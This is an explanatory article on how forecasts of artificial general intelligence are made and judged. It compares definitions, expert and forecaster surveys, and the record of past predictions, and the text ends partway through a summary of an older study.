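# How far away is artificial general intelligence? How forecasts are made, how to judge them, and why experts hesitate to give a date

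## Deciding what counts as artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies have made it their goal, but they define it differently, and the definition also varies across surveys and forecasts of when it will arrive. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone of this kind.

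The term "artificial general intelligence" is about thirty years old. An early definition comes from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, which describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes the passage in its primer *AGI*. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

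### Why chess has a finish line and general ability has none

Most early successes in AI were specialised. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nobody had to argue about whether the milestone had been reached, because the match had a clear winner. Forecasters could also track progress towards it with a single number, the rating of the best chess program. Later systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are also specialised. Both perform at a superhuman level, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) does not count them as superintelligence because each does so in only one domain.

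When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg what a machine would have to do to count as human-level, Legg answered that no single achievement would settle it (transcript in Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). He would want a very broad set of tests, followed by an adversarial stage in which people look for something that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they try hard and fail, the machine is probably AGI. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they searched. A later, stricter version of the proposal gives teams full access to every detail of the system and months to find a weak point.

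Others have tried to score generality. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take the abilities of a well-educated adult as the standard and use a well-tested psychological theory of human cognition to divide them into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with severe weakness in long-term memory. Forecasters can extrapolate from these scores, but somebody has to decide how much weight memory gets relative to mathematics. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds a similar list from psychology and neuroscience. It offers the list only as a starting point, since some human abilities may not matter in a machine and machines may have abilities that people lack.

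The standard for AGI also changes over time. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that people revise their criteria each time a specialised system masters something that seemed to need human intellect. Genewein and colleagues point out that "human level" itself rises as technology improves, because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Their paper avoids this problem by comparing AGI with today's people.

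### Reading a forecast

Today's leading general systems are models, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly changes those numbers so that the model's outputs come closer to examples or earn more reward. Compute is the computing work or capacity needed to train and run a model. Running the finished model costs money, as training does, which is why some definitions of AGI include a price.

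Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmarks give clear scores, but *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* explains that developers end up tuning their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed test covers only a small part of intelligence. Even a perfect score may therefore not show that a model is generally intelligent.

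Many quantities in AI grow exponentially, which means they multiply by the same factor in each period. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, compute doubles every six months and grows about a millionfold in ten years. Small errors in the rate also compound. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 1,024, while threefold growth multiplies it by 243.

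A good forecast spreads probability over a range of years. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, and the 10% and 90% dates show how unsure the forecaster is. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. (His estimates have since moved much earlier.) Reporting only "2032" would have hidden the real chances of an arrival within two years and of a wait of more than half a century.

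### The definitions in use

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step. "Most" is less clear, because it could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and the charter leaves open which humans the system must outperform.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, uses two much stricter milestones. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour as the point when the same holds for every occupation. For both milestones, Grace and colleagues told respondents to exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to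 consider feasibility, not adoption. Although the milestones look almost identical, their median forecasts are about 70 years apart. One explanation the researchers consider is that respondents thought of physical work when asked about "occupations" but not when asked about "tasks".

Researchers have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" to mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, also gives an older definition from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the term means a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine could meet that definition and still be far from doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker.

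The forecasting website Metaculus needs a milestone that a moderator can check, so it uses four tests. A single system must pass all of them:

- hold a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which human judges ask difficult questions to unmask it as a machine and fail;
- score highly on a benchmark of questions from many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews;
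- assemble a model car, with suitable robot hardware and written instructions.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls this definition both too strict and too loose. A system that already does office work and science might not count until it also passes the model car test. But none of the four tests requires long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

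The most exact definition based on work comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Because the definition covers every such occupation, falling short in just one would delay the date. Professionals' performance in 2025 is the benchmark, so the human standard does not rise over time.

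LEAP's date is also conditional. Panellists first gave the chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then the year they expect this if it happens. The median answer to the first question was 80%, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). This moves the experts' median from 2050 to roughly the later 2050s.

Legg sets a lower milestone, "minimal AGI", which is a system that can do the intellectual tasks that most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His next level is full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, followed by superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as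 The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). Hassabis has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Because they define AGI differently, Legg and Hassabis can give different dates for it without disagreeing about the technology.

Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that Legg's typical-person standard lowers the bar the two of them had publicly discussed a year earlier. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to standards that almost no person could meet, since people are the usual example of general intelligence. Both objections are reasonable, and the right standard depends on what the forecast is for. A typical-person standard suits the question of whether machines have become general. Someone who wants to know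 when AI could replace a law firm or a research laboratory needs an expert standard.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the word and uses a ladder of milestones:

- An **automated coder** is AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI.
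- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.
- **Superintelligence** lies as far above the best people as twice the distance between the best people and the median professional. If the median professional stands at 0 and the best at 1, superintelligence starts at 3.

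The lower rungs are deliberately narrow. The group forecasts when AI will take over AI research separately because that event could speed up everything after it. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence than the ladder does. They require a system to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts, on the scale of a whole research field.

| Milestone | Breadth | Skill level | Cost | Physical work |
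|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, unspecified | No limit | Unclear |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human cost | Not excluded |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Below human cost | Yes |
| Metaculus | Four tests | High scores; passes as human | No limit | Assembling a model car |
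| LEAP | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | Above the 90th-percentile professional | At most five times human cost | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Intellectual tasks people typically do | Typical person | No limit | No |
| Hassabis's AGI | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Up to the greatest achievements | No limit | Not specified |
| Automated coder | Coding at an AI company | Worth more than the whole coding staff | Worth it to the company | No |
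| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research | Better than a team of the best | Worth it to the company | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all intellectual tasks | Top experts | No limit | No |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all intellectual tasks | Far above the best people | No limit | No |

The choice of definition matters more as the expected date gets closer. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

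### Capability, deployment and change in society

Two people can share a definition of artificial general intelligence and still forecast different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability comes when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working. Change in society begins when large-scale effects appear in productivity, jobs or national security.

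The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The gaps may be shorter for AI because software spreads faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

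Some definitions are based on AI's effects on the economy or society. METR's primer lists one that counts a system as AGI once it generates $100 billion in profits, and another that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year. "Transformative AI" is AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts that use these definitions depend partly on predictions about customers, laws and investment. People who worry about losing control of AI also consider when other events will happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the time until humans are effectively out of the loop in AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Either could come before any visible effect on the economy.

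### One system under every definition

Suppose a company builds a system that can do any desk job better than 70% of the people in that profession. It programs so well that the company would rather lose its engineers than switch it off. It can work alone for several weeks and holds a conversation like a person. It costs twice as much as human labour, cannot control a robot, and has never produced a scientific theory of its own. The company uses it only internally.

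Legg would probably call this system minimal AGI if people searched for months and found no ordinary intellectual task that it fails. It also meets the standard of Genewein and colleagues, which is median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and it is an automated coder.

The system is not high-level machine intelligence, because it costs more than the workers it would replace. It has not brought full automation of labour, because it cannot drive a truck or operate on a patient. It cannot build the model car, so the Metaculus question stays open. It meets LEAP's price limit but falls short of the 90th percentile and is not for sale. It does not produce the highest kind of original work, which Hassabis would want, or complete the months-long expert-level projects that METR's primer requires. It also falls short of the ladder's higher rungs, which require research judgement that matches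 the best scientists'.

OpenAI's charter doesn't make clear whether the system qualifies. It does if "most economically valuable work" means most desk work, but it may not if the phrase also covers building, nursing and driving.

If the company then improved the system to the 95th percentile in every profession and sold it at the same price, it would count as AGI under LEAP's definition but still fail Metaculus's tests. A different system, with good conversation skills, good robot hands and high exam scores, could pass all four Metaculus tests but fall short of LEAP's definition because it loses track of any project longer than an afternoon.

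### A checklist for "AGI will arrive by year X"

- **What is the definition, and who decides?** The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it gives no definition, although the report grades its own predictions every year.
- **Better than whom?** A typical person, a good professional, the best expert and a large team are very different standards. Check also whether the comparison is with people of a fixed year.
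- **How much of the work?** "Most tasks" can arrive long before "every task". Look for physical work, and for projects that take weeks or months.
- **At what price?** A system that matches an expert at a hundred times the expert's wage would change little at first.
- **Which stage?** The date could refer to a system inside a laboratory, a product on sale or a measurable effect on the economy.
- **How likely?** "By 2030" might mean a 10% chance, an even chance or near certainty. Ask for the 10% and 90% dates along with the median.
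- **On what condition?** Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.
- **When did the forecaster make it?** Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts sharply in November 2026, less than three months after the previous set.

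## Asking experts and forecasters

Forecasters have no past cases of AGI to count, so many start by asking people who know AI well or have a good forecasting record. The answers now run from 2027 to 2116. Different definitions of AGI explain part of that range, but Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

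### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 with almost the same questions. For the largest survey, in October 2023, the team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the past year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part. Grace and colleagues published the full results in a journal two years later.

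A survey on the future of AI can easily attract people who already hold strong views about it. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method how the team tried to prevent this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. Few respondents were enthusiasts, and only 7.6% had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people.

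The team assigned questions at random, and 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (every task) while 774 gave dates for full automation of labour (every occupation). The table shows the year by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
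| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the respondents also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation of labour by 2037.

Between 2016 and 2022, the first median barely changed and the second moved 28 years further into the future. Both then moved much closer in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The survey also grew from two conferences to six venues in that time, which could have changed the mix of opinions. To check this, Grace and colleagues looked only at researchers from the original two conferences, who made up 58% of the sample, and found very similar views.

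AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and released it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The headline result is that researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought". But they answered almost two years before the results were released, so even the newest large survey of the field records what people believed in 2024.

### How thousands of answers become one date

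Each respondent describes a forecast with three points. Half of them, chosen at random, give the years by which they think the chance of reaching the milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero today, climbs towards 100% and can have a long tail, which makes it a natural choice for waiting times.

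Next they average the curves. If F₁(t) is the chance that the first respondent's curve gives for arrival within t years, and so on for all n respondents, the pooled curve is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the group's 50% date is the point where F(t) reaches 0.5.

Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers. Suppose one respondent in a hundred expects to wait a million years. The average of the hundred dates would be more than 10,000 years away, whatever the others answered. In an average of probabilities, that respondent's answer is roughly 0% for every year of interest, which lowers the average by at most one percentage point.

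But the pooled date can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people give 90%, 40% and 20% chances of arrival by 2035. The average is 50%, so the pooled date is 2035, even though two of the three put the chance below 50%.

The choice of curve also matters a good deal for distant dates. Full automation of labour reaches a 50% probability after 93 years. Respondents who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead gave none for year 93, so the gamma formula determines that part of their curves.

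Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around each pooled curve. The band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion. It does not show growing agreement, since individual forecasts remained as scattered as before.

### Why similar questions get answers decades apart

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave different forecasts depending on whether the survey fixed the years or the probabilities. A person with a settled forecast would give the same answers either way. Those who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The published figure of 2047 combines the two groups. Naming years also produced earlier forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

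Grace and colleagues do not give a cause. Part of it may be that people asked to name the year when a milestone has a 90% chance of being reached must accept that it will almost certainly come, and choose only when. People asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years don't have to accept that, and they may also take the question as a hint that half a century is a normal time to wait.

The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger, at 69 years, and has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys with published dates. It is also harder to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including deciding what to do next, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The two milestones should therefore arrive at about the same time.

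The questions differed in some details. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

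The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of employers, licences and customers, and the instruction to ignore adoption is easy to forget. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the survey professionally, describe full automation of labour as a milestone that requires economic deployment. If careful readers make that mistake, busy respondents probably made it too.

A third set of answers helps to judge between the two dates. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is far closer to the 24 years researchers gave for every task when asked directly than to the 93 they gave for every occupation. The projection may be too long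 because it ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their careers, compared with 17% in the first. It may also be too short, because matching people at everything depends on the slowest area rather than the typical one.

Most respondents probably had no forecast in mind and formed one on the spot from whatever the question suggested. The survey took about 15 minutes, and few of them had thought much about the subject before. Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged answers. They cite a more extreme case from another study, in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

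Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the wording stays the same. Among respondents who named years, the expected wait fell by a statistically significant amount from 2022 to 2023 for both milestones. The longer of the two 2023 figures for high-level machine intelligence, 34 years, was also shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. So researchers clearly moved towards earlier dates in 2023, but there may be no single date, whether 2040, 2057 or 2116, that they "really" expected.

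### The LEAP panel

LEAP surveys its members every month and asks for their reasons as well as their forecasts. Its panel is broader than that of the AI Impacts survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered that round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, and a sample of the public.

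The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a demanding definition that covers every desk job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

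Overall, the experts put the chance of artificial general intelligence at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, allowing for a 20% chance that it does not arrive before 2100.

The question's wording also makes the forecast dates later, because panellists had to predict when more than half of their colleagues would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects the technology in 2035, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts as AGI, should answer 2040.

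In a separate question, the experts rated AI on a scale of historical importance, where electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will rank at least as high as agriculture by 2040, whereas the median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Averages and medians are not exactly comparable, but many of the experts apparently think AI could transform society while still falling short of the definition of AGI in some professions.

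Individual panellists are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions to disagreement between experts and half to uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. Even someone who knew which expert to believe would therefore face a wide range of dates.

Superforecasters now give AGI much higher odds than they did in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a tournament that year in which superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. LEAP's superforecasters now give about 40% by 2047 (0.8 × 0.5). The earlier question was different, since it depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a doubling.

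### Forecasting communities

Anyone can make a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it at any time. The site's median forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues describe a longer shift, from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for the version of the question that involves robotics. Users can respond to a new model within days, whereas a survey of researchers takes a year or two to appear.

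In 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of expert forecasters, gave a median estimate of 2043 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. That estimate is now more than three years old, and it came before most of the progress that led other forecasters to change theirs.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows 15 forecasters, most of them individuals, who have each published at least two precise forecasts. As far as possible, it compares their dates for the same milestone, when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025 many moved them later, including the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed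 their date moved it earlier.

The FutureSearch post identifies a problem with this pattern. Someone who uses evidence well should not be able to guess the direction of their next revision. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance today but fully expects to say 60% next month already believes the chance is 60%. The post acknowledges that its author expects to revise in a particular direction. But the reversal in 2025 is a reason for caution, because anyone who had projected the earlier revisions forward would have moved the wrong way that year.

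### Company leaders

The shortest forecasts come mostly from people who build AI or follow it closely. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years.

Two founders of Google DeepMind gave newer forecasts in the autumn. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's standard is matching a typical person, while Hassabis's extends to matching the greatest scientists. If both forecasts are right, AI will go from the first level to the second in a year or two.

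Other leaders' forecasts are less precise. FutureSearch's comparison includes Amodei, but not Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. A remark in an interview that AGI is "a few years away" comes without a definition of AGI or the dates by which the speaker thinks it is 10% and 90% likely to arrive, so nobody can compare it properly with a survey or score it later.

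Some forecasters outside the companies now give dates as early as these. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately makes development much slower.

### The estimates side by side

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | October 2023 | 2047 |
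| The same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Samotsvety | AGI | 2023 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | Four tests, including assembling a model car | 2025 | 2031 |
| Company leaders, as summarised by Sarma and colleagues | AGI, roughly most economically valuable work | Early 2026 | Within one to four years |
| LEAP experts | Above the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job | April–May 2026 | 2050 if before 2100; later 2050s overall |
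| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Demis Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg | Intellectual tasks that most people can do | November 2026 | Before 2028 (65% chance) |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably 2027 |

The groups in the table answered at different times, so the gap between them may not be only a dispute between cautious outsiders and excited insiders. All three forecasts from autumn 2026 come from people deeply involved in AI, while the large groups last answered in the spring or earlier. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap would remain if LEAP's economists and the 2023 respondents answered again today.

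The definitions also differ. Legg's milestone could arrive in 2027 and LEAP's in 2045 without either forecast being wrong, because LEAP's is delayed if AI falls short in even one profession. Definitions explain less of the gap between LEAP and Hassabis, whose date is about twenty years earlier even though his standard is at least as demanding in most respects.

### What each group knows and what it stands to gain

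**AI researchers** know how the methods work and where they fail. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and may know little about investment, regulation or other non-technical influences. Most researchers work in a narrow area, and relatively few can see the leading companies' unreleased systems.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. A response rate of 15% is normal for such a large survey, but in principle it allows a large error. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. If everyone who did not reply had answered 0%, the average for all the people invited would be 7.5%, and if they had all answered 100%, it would be 92.5%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the people who did not reply.

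AI Impacts looked up demographic information about the researchers it invited. Women took part at about two thirds of the general rate, but they made up only around a tenth of those invited. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the general rate, and those who answered expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. A fully representative sample would therefore probably give a slightly earlier date. The median could shift by decades only if people who ignored the invitation differ from their colleagues in some way that demographic records do not show.

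The survey was anonymous and the $50 payment did not depend on the answer, so respondents had little to gain from giving an early or a late date, but also little reason to think hard. The organisers have closer ties to people who worry about AI risk, and critics have suggested that the results might suit their funders. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of it was spent on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias.

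**LEAP's experts** include economists and policy researchers, who bring knowledge that AI researchers lack about how slowly firms and institutions tend to change. This knowledge matters for a definition of AGI that includes price and sale on the market. It matters less for judging whether a system can do the work at all, where a think-tank economist may have no better information than a well-informed member of the public. Experts who agree to monthly surveys are also likely to be more interested in forecasting than their colleagues.

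**Superforecasters** are practised at giving probabilities and checking how often similar events have happened before. But their record comes from questions that closed fairly quickly, and nobody has yet tested them on forecasts decades ahead. Their habit of expecting slow change works well in politics, where change is usually slow, but it may mislead them about a technology that improves exponentially. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did.

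Metaculus users and independent forecasters follow the news closely and attach their names or scores to their answers. Reputation gives them a reason to be accurate, but a weak one for any question that may stay open until 2040. They choose to take part, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to do so. They also read each other's work. Some full-time forecasters have built an audience by predicting that AGI will arrive soon, which could make it awkward for them to announce a much later date.

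**Company leaders** have the best information about unreleased models and about how much AI already speeds up their own research. They also have the clearest financial interest in giving an early date, which helps attract investors and staff. But talk of imminent AGI can also attract regulators, and Amodei moved his date later during 2025, which would be surprising if his forecast were made purely for investors.

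Their employees share many of their expectations. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared its staff's expectations with those of American adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI could by then take over at least four fifths of their current work.

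This gap could have several causes. Staff may know more about what is coming. They also get more out of today's models, with 59% reporting that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and once there they spend their days with others who believe the same. The survey cannot separate these causes. The two groups differed mainly over how quickly AI's abilities will arrive, and largely agreed about the consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

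Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across several independent methods. But these groups are only partly independent. Researchers, panellists, Metaculus users and company staff all watched the same models appear, and many read the same commentary. If they had all overreacted to a run of impressive releases, their forecasts would show the same shift.

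News coverage also filters the forecasts that reach the public, because a close date makes a better story than a distant one. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. At the time, LEAP's median of 2050 was only six months old.

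## Checking how past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AGI are spread over almost a century, and one way to decide whom to believe is to look at how forecasters did on questions that already have answers. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

B = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores close to 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that has done worse than someone who knows nothing about the subject.

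*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's mid-year check on ten predictions, contains a typical miss. The forecaster had been 80% sure that by the end of 2026 no AI without special training would play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game after about 112,000 steps. In June, a newer Anthropic model, Fable, finished another in about 50 hours. The prediction's squared error is 0.8² = 0.64, which is a poor score, but one in five predictions made with 80% confidence should fail. It takes dozens of settled predictions to tell whether a forecaster's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time.

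Forecasts of AGI are harder to score. A median of 2050 is compatible with arrival in 2030 or 2080, so no single arrival date will prove the forecast wrong. Many of the best-known forecasts also did not include a probability.

### The early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published predictions for the next ten years, which *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes. They expected that a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and that computers would write music that critics would take seriously.

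The chess prediction is easy to judge. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects old AI predictions. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, so the wait was 39 years rather than the 10 that Simon and Newell expected. The theorem prediction is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but a stricter judge might say the prediction came true only in 2026.

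Simon went further in a 1965 book on automation, predicting that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can do. That is close to full automation of labour, which AI researchers surveyed in 2023 placed in 2116. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him.

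The statistician I. J. Good was more careful, writing in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, which is close to what people now call superintelligence.

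Simon's and Good's forecasts were both wrong, but Simon's should score worse because it was more confident. He gave no probability in 1965 but sounded nearly certain. If that means 95%, his Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) is 0.90. If Good's phrase "more probable than not" means 55%, his score is 0.30, only a little worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

These quotations are famous partly because they were so wrong, and they may not represent what most researchers of the time believed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares public statements with survey answers. Six public statements from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. There would be less than a 2% chance of this if early and late statements came from the same distribution. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed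 63 colleagues in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years, longer than in most modern surveys. That figure is rough because the survey seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years. People who made public statements were apparently more optimistic than their colleagues, and the same may be true today.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study, and its error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If the source gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

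The study reached four conclusions:

- Experts disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years common.
- The favourite answer was about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead.
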